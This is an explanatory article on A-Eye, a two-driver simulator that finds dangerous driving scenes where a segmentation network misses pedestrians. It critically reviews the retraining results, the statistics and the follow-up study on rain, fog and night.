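# A-Eye: Finding Dangerous Driving Scenes by Letting People Drive on an AI's Perception

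## The problem in 2021: rare dangerous scenes and the people who studied them

A-Eye is a driving simulator for finding traffic scenes in which an automated car's vision system makes dangerous mistakes. One person steers a virtual car while seeing only a neural network's interpretation of the camera image. A second person sees the ordinary image and takes over when an accident seems likely. Kowol, Bracke and Gottschalk (2022) added the scenes leading up to these takeovers to the network's training data. The retrained network recognised pedestrians in similar dangerous scenes better than networks trained without the added scenes.

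Engineers divide automated driving into perception, which turns camera images into a description of roads, cars and people, and the driving policy, which uses that description to choose how to steer and brake. A-Eye concerns perception only. Perception networks learn from images labelled with the correct answers, and they tend to fail on whatever those images lack. Test drives of automated vehicles had repeatedly ended in fatal accidents. Kowol's 2023 doctoral thesis, *Improving Neural Networks for Automated Driving using Corner Cases and Sensorfusion*, attributes each accident it cites to a chain of circumstances that led to a misreading of the situation.

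Kowol's thesis explains why the obvious remedy, recording such rare situations and training on them, is hard. Dangerous scenes seldom occur, so collecting many of them takes a lot of driving, and someone then has to label every image. Looking for danger on public roads also puts people at risk, while a closed test track leaves out most of the other road users who make traffic dangerous. A simulator avoids these problems because it supplies the correct labels automatically and nobody gets hurt in it. But its streets look artificial and its pedestrians move unnaturally, and a network that does well there may do worse on real images.

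### Scoring what a network perceives

The AI's perception here is semantic segmentation, which assigns every pixel of an image to a class such as road, car or pedestrian. The network computes a score for each class at each pixel and picks the class with the highest score. *Towards Corner Case Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Bolte, Bär and colleagues, 2019) uses 19 classes, from road and sky to person and bicycle. On a screen, the result is an image made of flat patches of colour. Clothing and window panes disappear, and two overlapping pedestrians merge into one patch. Most of that loss is intended, because for driving it matters more that a person is there than what the person is wearing. More troublingly, Bolte and colleagues point out that the network assigns even an unknown object to one of the known classes, and that modern networks tend to be overconfident when they classify.

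Researchers usually grade a segmentation by intersection over union (IoU). For a given class, it divides the pixels that the network labelled correctly by all the pixels that belong to the class, either in truth or in the prediction:

IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

Here TP (true positives) is the number of pixels of the class that the network found, FP (false positives) is the number it wrongly gave to the class, and FN (false negatives) is the number it missed. Suppose a pedestrian covers 100 pixels, and the network labels 90 pixels as pedestrian, 60 on the person and 30 on the wall behind. There are then 60 true positives, 30 false positives and 40 false negatives, so the IoU is 60/130, or about 0.46. IoU ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. It is much stricter than pixel accuracy, the share of all pixels with the right label. In an image of 500,000 pixels with no other errors,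 these 70 wrong pixels would leave the accuracy at about 99.99%.

The mean IoU, or mIoU, averages the IoU over all classes, so a large drop in one class may barely change it. With the 16 classes that Kowol and colleagues used, a fall in the pedestrian IoU from 0.80 to 0.48 lowers the mIoU by only 0.02. The pedestrian IoU alone shows this drop, but it can still be high when the network misses a person. If a pedestrian near the car covers 9,900 pixels and another further away covers 100, a network that labels the first perfectly and misses the second entirely scores 0.99 for the class.

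Breitenstein, Heidecker and colleagues (2023), in *What Does Really Count?*, trace the trouble to the fact that IoU gives every pixel the same weight, whatever its class or position. They proposed multiplying the errors in the denominator by a weight that rises with the danger:

weighted IoU = TP / (TP + (FP + FN) × w)

With a weight of 2, the pedestrian's score in the first example drops from 0.46 to 0.30. In their own illustration, nine pairs of true and predicted shapes all have an ordinary IoU of 0.47, and the weighted score falls to 0.37 when the shape represents a person close to the car. This measure came a year after A-Eye, which used the ordinary IoU and reported the pedestrian class separately from the mean. Separate reporting keeps the other classes from diluting the pedestrian score, but large, near pedestrians still count more than small ones.

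### What counts as a corner case

In engineering, a corner case is a situation outside the normal operating range of a device. There was no agreed definition for driving, and Bolte and colleagues, at the Technical University of Braunschweig and Volkswagen, offered the first. They define a corner case as a relevant object in a relevant location that a modern automated driving system cannot predict. An aircraft that suddenly enters the top of the picture is unpredictable, but it does not qualify because it has no bearing on the driving. A pedestrian who behaves erratically far from the car's path does not qualify either, because the location is irrelevant. Bolte and colleagues also exclude critical situations that the system can predict, reasoning that it will then deal with them.

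They meant the definition as a plan for a detector. One network predicts the next frame of video from the preceding ones, and the difference between the predicted and actual frames measures the surprise. A segmentation network identifies and locates objects, and eight classes of movable things count as relevant. A third component combines surprise and relevance into a score between 0 and 1. Such a detector could warn a car while driving or sift recorded video for the few scenes worth training on. But it relies on the segmentation network to identify a surprising patch of the image as a pedestrian, so a pedestrian whom that network misses may never count as relevant. A-Eye was designed to find these missed pedestrians.

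Later work sorted corner cases by where the trouble arises. Jasmin Breitenstein and co-authors drew up a scheme for cameras in 2020, and Heidecker, Breitenstein and colleagues (2021), in *An Application-Driven Conceptualization of Corner Cases for Perception in Highly Automated Driving*, extended it to radar and to LiDAR, which measures distance with laser light. Their version has four layers, and Kowol's thesis adopts it:

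| Layer | Where the trouble arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | The hardware or physics of the sensor | A broken camera lens |
| Content | Something unusual within a single image | An animal on the road |
| Temporal | Movement over several images | A child running after a ball |
| Method | What the network has not learned | A network trained in sunshine and used in fog |

The content layer is the broadest. It includes changes to the whole setting, such as left-hand traffic, and familiar things in unusual places or numbers, such as a fallen tree or a street full of demonstrators.

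Kowol explains that the sensor, content and temporal layers cover scenes that a human driver would find unusual, whereas the method layer covers failures of a particular network. A scene can be unusual to a driver without causing such a failure. Kowol ran a segmentation network on an image of a crowd in the road, a clear example of the content layer that the training data had not contained in this form, and the network handled it well. A network can also fail on a street that human drivers would find ordinary, if its training didn't cover such scenes.

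A-Eye targets the method layer because more data can repair such gaps. If a network mislabels pedestrians because it has seen too few like them, more examples of similar pedestrians should help. Statisticians call this kind of uncertainty epistemic, meaning that it comes from a lack of knowledge and shrinks as knowledge grows. Extra images can't fix a sensor fault such as a broken lens, so Kowol's thesis addresses sensor faults by combining camera and radar.

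*A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (2025) later drew the same distinction more forcefully. It argues that many standard corner cases are risky but well known, such as an object that comes out from behind an obstacle and leaves little time to react. These cases test the car's behaviour more than its perception, since a network may recognise the object well as soon as it is visible. The paper instead defines corner cases by the kinds of image that are scarce in the training data. A-Eye's target is narrower, because it includes scarce images only if someone could get hurt. Kowol defines a corner case as a safety-critical situation that is hard for the algorithm because the training data did not represent it.

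### A search that relies on people

Hanno Gottschalk studies errors of this sort. *Hanno Gottschalk (TU Berlin) on Automated Driving Using AI*, a profile by the Berlin mathematics network MATH+, says that he began in quantum field theory, spent four years at Siemens Energy and worked at the University of Wuppertal from 2011 until 2023, when he moved to the Technical University of Berlin. His group first developed ways to estimate the uncertainty in a perception network's labels, and then ways to detect objects that the network's training did not cover. He prefers the term "automated" driving to "autonomous" driving because autonomy suggests a freedom that algorithms do not have.

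The foreword to Kowol's doctoral thesis states that Kowol wrote most of both simulator papers and implemented and conducted all of their experiments, with advice from the co-authors. Stefan Bracke, who holds Wuppertal's chair of reliability engineering and risk analytics, supervised the thesis, and Gottschalk co-supervised it. Two student assistants, Natalie Grabowsky and Ben Hamscher, did the driving.

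The German economics ministry funded the work through KI Data Tooling, a joint project of universities and companies (KI is German for AI). According to the University of Kassel's *KI Data Tooling*, the project began in April 2020 with Kassel and 17 other partners and aimed to build tools that automatically identify cases an AI covers badly, with pedestrians and other vulnerable road users as the test case. The project's final report, also called *KI Data Tooling*, describes the broader aim as providing cheap and reliable data for training and validating the AI functions of automated vehicles.

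A-Eye was part of a project devoted largely to automatic tools, but it left the choice of scenes to people. Kowol and colleagues assume that AI systems perform impressively at particular tasks but do not understand safety in traffic. People get tired and distracted at the wheel, but they are good at sensing when a scene could become dangerous. More data alone would not give AI systems this sense, because even a very large collection of labelled images may do little to help with the rare moments when someone is at serious risk.

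Kowol and colleagues compare their method with active learning, a family of techniques for getting more out of a limited labelling budget. In standard active learning, the algorithm picks the examples that a person should label next, commonly those it is least certain about. A-Eye also looks for useful examples, but the safety driver chooses them. This helps because a network's uncertainty doesn't always indicate danger. The network may be very unsure about the edge of a distant hedge, yet quite sure that the patch of grey ahead is road when a person is standing on it. An algorithm that queries by uncertainty would select the hedge for labelling, while the safety driver would brake for the person. Braking also marks the scene as relevant, which Bolte and colleagues had tried to capture in a score.

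The argument is plausible, but the 2022 experiments do not test it directly. Kowol and colleagues compared their corner cases with ordinary scenes and with scenes that contained extra pedestrians, but not with scenes picked by an active-learning algorithm, so it remains an assumption that people choose better than an algorithm does. They also did not measure how well their drivers judged risk. People are also slow at this work. An algorithm can rank thousands of stored images without supervision, whereas A-Eye needs two drivers for every minute of driving and finds only the failures that happen to cause trouble during the drive.

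The simulator was also meant to show the public what an AI perceives. Kowol and colleagues connect this with human-centred AI, a movement that aims to let people understand and influence AI systems. A visitor in the semantic driver's seat has to drive through traffic using only the coloured patches. For demonstrations, Kowol also tried a version with three monitors, which gives a wider view but shows only about 11 images per second, compared with 30 on one monitor. That was too slow for the experiments, but visitors hardly noticed, and by Kowol's account it made a lasting impression on almost everyone. Visitors see only the output of perception. The patches do not show why the network mistook a person for road, and the visitor makes the decisions that a self-driving car would leave to its driving policy.

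This side of the work may explain why Kowol and colleagues presented the paper at CHIRA, a conference on computer-human interaction held in Valletta on 27 and 28 October 2022. They had posted a preprint on 22 February and posted a revised version in October. The sequel, *survAIval* (Kowol, Bracke and Gottschalk, 2023), appeared in May 2023 and used the same simulator to study driving in rain, in fog and at night. Kowol had submitted the thesis, which incorporates both papers, in March 2023 and defended it on 15 September.

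## How two drivers in one simulated car produce a corner case

A-Eye's two drivers each have a seat, a steering wheel, pedals and a monitor. The semantic driver steers by the network's coloured patches, while the safety driver sees the ordinary image and acts like a driving instructor. The car drives in CARLA, an open-source simulator built on a video-game engine. Kowol chose it partly because anyone may change its code, and A-Eye needed a component that CARLA lacked.

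### From simulated street to coloured patches

In CARLA, a sensor is a component that attaches to a vehicle and returns data about its surroundings. The simulator includes an ordinary colour camera and a segmentation camera, which can give the correct class of every pixel because CARLA generates the scene. Kowol added an "inference sensor", which shows a neural network's segmentation of the colour camera's image.

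The inference sensor converts each camera image into the network's numerical input format. The network segments the image and outputs a grid of class numbers. The sensor replaces each number with a colour, and a display program shows the result on the semantic driver's monitor. The driver steers or brakes, CARLA moves the car, and the camera supplies the next frame.

This loop has to run fast, because a car at 50 km/h covers about 14 metres a second. Kowol was aiming for 24 images per second, the rate of cinema film, at which movement looks fluid. Kowol's first attempts produced only about one image per second. They ran DeepLabV3, a segmentation network with up to 61 million adjustable parameters, on images of 2560 × 1280 pixels.

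Halving the width and height of the images raised the rate to between four and five images per second and barely affected the segmentation. At 320 × 160 pixels, DeepLabV3 exceeded the target rate, but its segmentation was far too inaccurate. Kowol therefore settled on 1280 × 640 and switched to Fast-SCNN, a network with about 1.1 million parameters. Fast-SCNN saves time by splitting the work between two branches, one that preserves fine detail and one that processes a smaller version of the image to capture the scene as a whole.

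Even then, each frame took 118.84 milliseconds, which allows about eight frames per second. The network needed only 13 milliseconds. More than half the time was spent assigning colours, because the program worked through the classes one by one. Kowol rewrote this step to convert the whole grid at once and removed an unnecessary conversion between image formats. TensorRT, NVIDIA software that adapts a trained network to a particular graphics card, then made the network faster.

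| Step | At first (ms) | After the code changes (ms) | With TensorRT (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing the image | 37.19 | 18.94 | 18.94 |
| Running the network | 13.24 | 13.24 | 5.15 |
| Turning classes into colours | 65.64 | 4.22 | 4.22 |
| Displaying the result | 2.77 | 4.92 | 4.92 |
| Total | 118.84 | 41.32 | 33.23 |

The final version shows about 30 images per second, so at 50 km/h the semantic driver gets a new one roughly every half metre.

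A-Eye can only examine networks that run in real time, which rules out larger, slower ones. On Cityscapes, a standard collection of labelled street images, Fast-SCNN has an mIoU of 0.68, while the best of the fast networks that Kowol considered reaches 0.77. This restriction is somewhat realistic, because an automated car also has to perceive its surroundings in real time.

### The takeover

The safety driver's controls always have priority. At every time step, the program checks whether the safety driver is pressing a pedal or has moved the wheel since the previous step. If so, the safety driver controls the car and a counter goes up by one. If not, the semantic driver controls the car and the counter returns to zero. Once the counter passes a set threshold, the program registers an intervention and ends the drive.

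Kowol added the counter because the program at first treated the slightest movement of the safety driver's wheel as an intervention, which made smooth driving impossible. The threshold is low enough that a deliberate takeover registers within milliseconds.

Each intervention saves the last three seconds of the drive. CARLA's recorder stores the positions and properties of all road users, so Kowol and colleagues could replay a scene and capture it with any sensor, from any angle. For the training data, they captured colour images and CARLA's correct labels at 10 frames per second, so one intervention gives 30 labelled images and 50 interventions give 1,500. The new training data excludes the network's faulty segmentation, which serves only to lead the semantic driver into dangerous situations.

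### The first campaign

To prepare the network for the first drives, Kowol and colleagues generated 85 scenes of 60 images each, or 5,100 images. The scenes came from seven maps with city streets, highways and country roads, and each map had 50 to 150 other road users. The sun was always well above the horizon, with few clouds and no rain or fog.

The researchers deliberately stopped training the network after five epochs, or passes through all the images. The networks they later trained for comparison went through 200. The network could recognise the road and road users but did poorly on distant objects. It made errors often enough that the drivers did not have to wait long for one.

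Kowol and colleagues describe this as accelerated testing, an engineering practice that uses harsher conditions than normal to expose a product's weaknesses sooner. They repeat the usual warning that engineers must check whether such results apply to normal use. A half-trained network may fail in scenes that a fully trained one would handle easily, so the researchers used fully trained networks to judge whether the collected scenes were useful.

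The two student assistants practised on the rig first and then spent equal time in each role. They had to obey the traffic rules and drive no faster than 50 km/h. After each intervention, they noted the distance and duration of the drive and chose one of four labels: overlooked pedestrian, overlooked vehicle, breach of traffic rules, or boredom. On average, they drove 3.34 km between interventions, which takes at least four minutes. At that rate, 50 interventions require about 167 km of driving. The group wanted 50 interventions involving pedestrians, so the real distance was longer if some had other causes.

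One scene kept for testing shows the kind of failure the group was looking for. A pedestrian is crossing the road with a slope directly behind him that makes the road seem to end at the horizon. A person can easily see him in the ordinary image, but even fully trained networks segmented him badly if their training had not included corner cases.

A semantic driver who sees such an image has little reason to slow down, because the patch that should represent a person is incomplete or missing. The safety driver sees someone in the road and brakes. The counter passes its threshold, the drive ends, and the replay produces 30 images in which every pixel of the pedestrian is labeled correctly.

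### What an intervention measures

Kowol and colleagues say that one of their main contributions is using the rig to test the safety of perception separately from the driving policy. In a complete automated car, it is hard to tell which of the two caused a failure. *CARLA* (2017), the paper that introduced the simulator, describes a typical design in which a segmentation network finds the lanes and obstacles, a planner sets points for the car to follow, and a controller steers towards them. If such a car hits a pedestrian, the network may have missed the person, or the planner may have chosen badly despite correct information. A-Eye keeps the network and replaces the planner and controller with a human driver.

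Driving on the network's output shows which segmentation errors affect driving, which grading the segmentation alone does not. *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors* (2023) notes that better perception should make safe driving easier, but that the exact relationship between perception scores and driving performance is unclear.

An automatic planner can also do this job. *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (2020) proposed scoring a perception system by how much its output influences such a planner. When people compared different detections of the same scene, they agreed with this score significantly more often than with existing measures. A planner can also repeat the test thousands of times, but the result then depends on the planner's weaknesses.

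Human drivers add another complication because they interpret what they see. The half-trained network often labelled small areas as vehicles or pedestrians when nothing was there. At first the semantic drivers braked suddenly for these false objects, but with practice they learned to ignore them because the preceding frames had shown an empty road. In their sequel, Kowol and colleagues acknowledge that this learning may have hidden some of the network's failures.

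The intervention rate can therefore fall while the network stays the same, and we learn less from a safe drive than from a dangerous one. If an attentive person cannot drive safely on the network's output, that output probably lacks something important. But even if the person drives safely, an automatic policy using the same output might still brake hard for a pedestrian who does not exist.

The display also showed the semantic driver the current traffic-light phase in the upper right corner and the car's speed at the top centre, because the driver could not otherwise have followed the rules. The drives therefore did not test whether the network could recognise a red light. Segmentation can mark a patch as a road sign but cannot convey what the sign means, and more training images would not change that. In one drive described in Kowol's thesis, the car turned the wrong way into a one-way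 street, which Kowol attributes to an overlooked sign.

Other recorded scenes had little to do with perception. *Space, Time, and Interaction* (Rösch, Heidecker and colleagues, 2022) classifies unusual movements in traffic by their cause, and Kowol, a co-author, supplied two examples from the A-Eye drives. In one, an oncoming car took a bend too fast and crossed into the path of the test car, which was obeying the rules. In the other, a bus at a roundabout let a cyclist pass, and the test car hit the cyclist, who had been hidden behind the bus. Rösch and colleagues attribute the second accident to decision-making, because no camera could have seen the cyclist and a careful driver would have allowed for one. Kowol's thesis gives the same explanation in the text but calls the case a perception error in the caption.

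Rösch and colleagues warn that naming a single cause is often impossible. If a driver blinded by low winter sun fails to give way, the cause could be the light, the driver's inattention or a decision to approach too fast. The A-Eye examples illustrated a classification, so they don't show how common such cases were. Kowol and colleagues don't report how many interventions received each of their four labels, which would have given a rough idea of their frequency. They nevertheless treat an intervention as a sign that the network recognised the situation poorly.

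The rate also depends on the safety driver. Companies that test automated cars on public roads have the same problem with disengagements, when a car leaves automated mode. *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes a study in which test drivers initiated 80% of disengagements, either because a manoeuvre made them uncomfortable or as a precaution because they did not trust the car enough. A nervous safety driver would produce more corner cases than a relaxed one from the same network, and A-Eye had only two safety drivers. The boredom label deals with the most obvious false alarms, and in the sequel Kowol and colleagues treat boredom as a separate reason for a drive to end. In 2022 they planned to measure the drivers' reaction times and attention in later work.

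More pedestrians or narrower streets would probably also have shortened the 3.34 km between interventions, even with the same network. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues that the rates in the disengagement reports California collected from manufacturers likewise reflect both the system and the test conditions.

A control experiment in which the same two people drove the same routes, both seeing the clear image, would have helped to separate the network's errors from the driver's. Any interventions would then have come from ordinary driving mistakes, other road users or an overcautious safety driver. Kowol and colleagues report no such drives. If the safety driver had still intervened once every 33 km, these ordinary causes would account for about a tenth of the interventions in the first campaign. At one intervention every 6.7 km, they would account for half.

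Mistakes of this kind are likely on a rig with a single monitor and no motion feedback. The steering wheel was not fully realistic either, because its force feedback did not work properly under Linux and Kowol could set only a fixed resistance.

The closest comparison is remote driving, in which a person steers a real car from a distant control station. *Learning from Disengagements* (2025) describes a setup much like A-Eye's, with a safety driver in the car who can override the remote driver by pressing a pedal or moving the wheel. *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (2025) counted 183 takeovers due to remote drivers' errors in 14,291.65 km around Las Vegas, or one every 78 km. If the A-Eye drivers had made mistakes at that rate, their mistakes would have caused only about one in 23 interventions.

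The poor image therefore plausibly caused most of the interventions in the first campaign, but the comparison is loose. The Las Vegas figure excludes takeovers due to technical failures or other people's bad driving. Remote drivers also know that a mistake could injure someone, whereas a crash in CARLA harms no one. The missing control matters more when the network is better, because ordinary driving mistakes then make up a larger share of the interventions.

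## What the drives and the retraining showed, 2022 to 2023

The first campaign produced 1,500 labelled images from 50 dangerous scenes with pedestrians. Kowol and colleagues used these images to retrain the network and measured whether it segmented pedestrians better. Later the two student assistants drove using the retrained networks, to see whether dangerous moments became rarer. The preprint of February 2022 reports only the retraining, and these drives first appear in the October version.

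### Retraining on the new scenes

Replacing 1,500 of the original 5,100 training images with the new ones kept the amount of data constant but raised the average number of pedestrian pixels per scene from 3,584 to 6,216. A network might improve simply because its training images contained more pedestrians, whether or not they were in danger. Kowol and colleagues therefore built a third set of the same size from ordinary scenes with extra pedestrians, which averaged 6,101 pedestrian pixels per scene.

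The researchers trained Fast-SCNN for 200 epochs on each set and averaged the results over five runs. They tested it on 21 further corner cases and, separately, on 21 ordinary scenes, with 30 images per scene.

| Training set | Pedestrian IoU, critical scenes | mIoU, critical scenes | Pedestrian IoU, ordinary scenes | mIoU, ordinary scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 0.4600 | 0.6954 | 0.4937 | 0.7610 |
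| Extra pedestrians | 0.5399 | 0.6911 | 0.5586 | 0.7554 |
| Corner cases | 0.5683 | 0.7173 | 0.5384 | 0.7517 |

In the critical scenes, the corner cases raised the pedestrian IoU by 10.8 points (hundredths of IoU). Extra pedestrians alone raised it by 8.0 points, so about three quarters of the gain did not require dangerous scenes. In ordinary scenes, the network trained with extra pedestrians recognised people best, by 2.0 points.

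According to the paper's text, extra pedestrians had no positive effect on the IoU of the pedestrian class, while the corner cases improved it by 2.19%. These statements don't match the pedestrian column, but they match the mIoU column for the critical scenes, where extra pedestrians lowered the score slightly and corner cases raised it by 0.0219. The text seems to report the average over all classes as the pedestrian score. Kowol and colleagues had made the same statements beside the same figures in the February preprint, and Kowol's thesis repeats them. The error understates how much pedestrian recognition improved, but it also hides how well the simpler remedy of adding pedestrians worked.

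The mIoU results raise another doubt. With 16 classes, a 10.8-point gain for pedestrians lifts the mean by only about 0.7 points, so most of the 2.2-point rise must come from the other 15 classes. It isn't obvious why scenes chosen for endangered pedestrians should improve recognition of everything else. One possible reason is that the critical test scenes and the added training scenes came from the same rig, so they may resemble each other in ways unrelated to danger, such as where the students liked to drive or how the car moved in the seconds before a takeover. A fourth training set of uneventful scenes recorded on the rig would have shown how much this resemblance contributed.

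It is also hard to judge how stable the 2.8-point advantage is. Kowol and colleagues give the averages of the five runs but not their spread. The 630 critical test images come from only 21 scenes, and images taken within the same three seconds look much alike.

### Driving on the retrained networks

In the second campaign, the students drove on the three fully trained networks, with the same maps and good weather as before. They did not know which training set had been used for the network they were driving on. This precaution mattered because a safety driver who expected one network to do better might have waited longer before braking.

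| Training set | Distance (km) | Corner cases | Distance divided by corner cases (km) | Mean distance reported (km) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 121.32 | 13 | 9.33 | 7.73 |
| Extra pedestrians | 163.09 | 21 | 7.77 | 7.52 |
| Corner cases | 153.38 | 11 | 13.94 | 13.84 |

Kowol and colleagues later wrote that a corner case took almost twice as long to occur with the corner-case network as with the other two. That follows from the reported means, but the natural network's mean doesn't match its total distance. Thirteen drives of 7.73 km make about 100 km, which leaves 21 km unaccounted for. For the corner-case network, the gap is only about 1 km. The means probably cover only the drives that ended in a corner case. Leaving out the distance driven without a corner case makes the natural network look worse than it was. Including it reduces the corner-case network's advantage over the natural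 network from a factor of 1.8 to 1.5.

A factor of 1.5 could easily be due to chance with so few events. *Breaking hypothesis testing for failure rates* (2020) explains a simple way to check, which *Bayesian index of superiority and the p-value of the conditional test* (2016) traces to a 1940 paper by Przyborowski and Wilenski. Suppose two networks cause corner cases at the same constant rate per kilometre. Each corner case is then equally likely to fall on any kilometre driven, so the corner cases should divide between the networks roughly in proportion to the distance driven with each.

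The natural and corner-case networks together had 24 corner cases in 274.70 km. The corner-case network drove 55.8% of that distance, so it should have had about 13.4 of them, and it had 11. The probability of 11 or fewer is the sum of the binomial probabilities from k = 0 to 11:

P = Σ C(24, k) × 0.558^k × 0.442^(24 − k) ≈ 0.22

Doubling this to allow for a difference in either direction gives 0.43. The same calculation for the corner-case network and the one with extra pedestrians gives 0.15. Neither is below the conventional threshold of 0.05. These values are based on counts from Kowol and colleagues, who did not publish a test of this kind.

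The true uncertainty may be even larger, because the test assumes that corner cases arrive at a constant rate. If they did, the standard deviation of the distances between them would be about equal to the mean. For the natural network, the standard deviation was 14.25 km, almost twice the reported mean. One lucky drive of about 55 km among a dozen of about 4 km would produce such figures.

The network with extra pedestrians needed the most interventions per kilometre, even though it recognised pedestrians better than the natural network in both tests. Pedestrian IoU may be a poor guide to how safely a person can drive using the image, or this difference may also be due to chance. If the corner-case network really is 1.5 times better than the natural one, a study would need roughly 200 corner cases to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At the rates and speeds of the second campaign,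 collecting them would take about 2,300 km of driving, or 130 hours at the wheel for both drivers.

### How much the half-trained network sped up the search

In 2022 Kowol and colleagues compared the half-trained network's 3.34 km between interventions with 67,620 km between accidents of automated cars on real roads, which is about 20,000 times as far. The 2023 paper and the thesis replace the second figure with 775,335 km, which raises the ratio to about 232,000, although the rig had not changed. The new figure comes from a review of 128 accidents between 2014 and 2018 and counts only the 6% or more that the review linked directly to misbehaviour by the automated car.

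The older figure comes from *Examining accident reports involving autonomous vehicles in California* (Favarò, Nader and colleagues, 2017), which counted 26 accidents in about 1.09 million miles of testing. The automated car was not at fault in 22 of them, and a person was driving it manually in two of the other four. In most of the 26, another vehicle hit the automated car from behind. Better perception by the automated car would have prevented few of these accidents.

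Neither ratio measures acceleration, because that would require comparing the same kind of failure in the same system. Both ratios compare collisions on real roads with precautionary takeovers in a simulator. Takeovers are supposed to prevent collisions, so they would be much more frequent than collisions even with an equally good network. The real cars also had their own driving policies and more than one kind of sensor.

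Disengagements from automated mode are more comparable to A-Eye's interventions. Favarò and colleagues mention 5,326 of them in roughly the same period. That is about one every 330 km, although the mileage leaves out manufacturers that reported no accidents. With this figure the ratio would be about 100, but it would still compare different cars in different traffic.

The second campaign allows a much better comparison, because it used the same rig, maps and drivers. With the fully trained natural network, there was one corner case every 7.73 km by the reported mean, or every 9.33 km by the total distance. Corner cases were about 2.3 to 2.8 times as frequent with the network whose training was stopped early. Part of this difference may still be due to the drivers, who had more practice by the second campaign and had learned to ignore false objects.

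A saving of that size is still useful, though it is far from a factor of thousands. At 9.33 km each, 50 corner cases would have taken about 467 km instead of 167 km, which is about 17 extra hours at the speed of the second campaign.

### Rain, fog and night

In the 2023 paper *survAIval*, Kowol and colleagues examined whether manufacturers should equip a car with one network for all conditions or a specialised network for each. They started with a baseline network trained only on clear daytime images. They then made three "experts" by training the baseline further on rain, fog or night, using 2,100 additional images for each condition. They also gave a fifth, "universal" network further training on all three conditions.

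The students drove on two city maps for at most 600 seconds at a time, and for 120 minutes in total with each combination of network and weather. They used the baseline and the universal network in all four conditions, and each expert network only in its own. The 160 drives covered 407 km and produced 48 corner cases.

| Weather | Network | Corner cases in 120 minutes | Pedestrian IoU | mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
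| Clear | Baseline | 4 | 0.487 | 0.759 |
| Clear | Universal | 1 | 0.451 | 0.657 |
| Rain | Baseline | 5 | 0.368 | 0.586 |
| Rain | Expert | 0 | 0.485 | 0.718 |
| Rain | Universal | 3 | 0.471 | 0.734 |
| Fog | Baseline | 13 | 0.024 | 0.207 |
| Fog | Expert | 0 | 0.301 | 0.596 |
| Fog | Universal | 1 | 0.326 | 0.644 |
| Night | Baseline | 17 | 0.063 | 0.191 |
| Night | Expert | 1 | 0.402 | 0.655 |
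| Night | Universal | 3 | 0.369 | 0.694 |

In clear weather, the baseline had a corner case every 30 minutes on average, and the natural network in the second campaign had one every 32 minutes. Four corner cases are not many, but it is reassuring that the rig gave similar rates for similar networks on two occasions.

Kowol and colleagues analysed the drives with survival analysis, a set of methods that medical researchers use to study how long patients live. Here a corner case takes the place of a death. A drive that reaches 600 seconds without one is "censored", meaning that its survival time is known only to be at least 600 seconds. Survival analysis includes such drives, whereas the means from the second campaign seem to have left them out.

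The survival curve shows the estimated share of drives that are still free of corner cases after a given time. The Kaplan-Meier estimator computes it by multiplying the shares that survive each successive interval:

S(t) = Π (nᵢ − dᵢ) / nᵢ

where nᵢ is the number of drives still under way at the start of interval i and dᵢ is the number that have a corner case during it. For the baseline, the curve falls to 63.24% after 300 seconds and 42.65% after 600. These percentages correspond to 43 and then 29 of 68 drives. Since every drive without a corner case ran to the end, the last value is simply the share of drives in which nothing happened.

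This curve lumps all four kinds of weather together, and the experts never drove in clear weather. To separate the effect of the network from that of the weather, Kowol and colleagues fitted a Cox proportional hazards model. The hazard h(t) is the rate at which corner cases occur at time t among drives that have not yet had one. The model multiplies a common hazard h₀(t) by a factor for each condition:

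h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(β₁Z₁ + … + βₚZₚ)

Each Z describes the drive, for example 1 for night and 0 for day, and exp(β) is the hazard ratio. A ratio of 0.5 means the condition halves the rate of corner cases.

The hazard ratio relative to the baseline was 0.02 for the experts (95% confidence interval 0.00 to 0.17) and 0.17 for the universal network (0.08 to 0.38). Night multiplied the hazard by 5.83 (2.23 to 15.22). The first two ratios are close to those from the raw counts. In equal driving time in bad weather, the baseline had 35 corner cases, the universal network had 7 and the experts had 1.

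The ratios for rain and fog, both 1.01, are not directly comparable with the one for night, because night is either on or off while the intensity of rain and fog runs up to 100. The 1.01 is the factor for a single step, which compounds to about 2.7 over 100 steps. Because the ratios are rounded to two decimals, the compounded figure could be anywhere from about 1.6 to 4.4. The intervals for both conditions include 1, so the data do not show whether either has an effect.

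Some of the additional corner cases at night could reflect the safety driver's caution. Kowol and colleagues state that the drivers did not know which weather they were driving in, but the safety driver watches the ordinary image, which clearly shows rain, fog and darkness. The safety driver may therefore brake earlier on a dark street.

Further training on bad weather clearly helped. The difference between 35 corner cases and 7 is far too large to be chance, and the segmentation scores also improved. But the baseline was easy to beat, since its mIoU fell by 55 points between clear weather and fog. *LiDSeg* (Leta, Kyrkou and colleagues, 2026) reports that two other fast networks lost about 15 and 22 points when they segmented Cityscapes images with dense artificial fog instead of clear ones.

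Kowol and colleagues go further and conclude that expert networks seem more suitable than a universal network, because a network for all conditions has to compromise. The evidence is a split of 1 corner case against 7. If both kinds of network were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur with probability 0.07. This is suggestive but just misses the usual 0.05 threshold, and with a split of 2 against 6 the probability would have been 0.29. The confidence intervals for the two hazard ratios also overlap.

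Such small counts can easily mislead. In the clear-weather drives, the universal network had 1 corner case and the baseline had 4, even though the baseline segmented clear images better, both for pedestrians and overall. These counts are therefore weak evidence that training on fog and darkness makes a network safer in clear weather.

The segmentation scores do not clearly favour the experts either. The experts recognised pedestrians better in rain and at night but worse in fog, and the universal network had the higher mIoU in all three conditions. *ACDC* (2021) compared the two approaches on real street photographs taken in fog, rain and snow and at night. Networks trained on all the conditions generally outscored experts trained on one, across conditions and types of network, and they also outscored combinations of experts. *ACDC* measured segmentation, not driving, so experts may still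 make fewer of the mistakes that matter for driving, but eight corner cases are weak evidence that they do.

A-Eye urges caution about "such a few data points" but maintains that a trend seems to emerge. Kowol writes in the thesis that the data are not yet significant enough. A-Eye also argues that experts save development time, since a manufacturer could add a network for snowy regions or left-hand traffic without retraining the rest.

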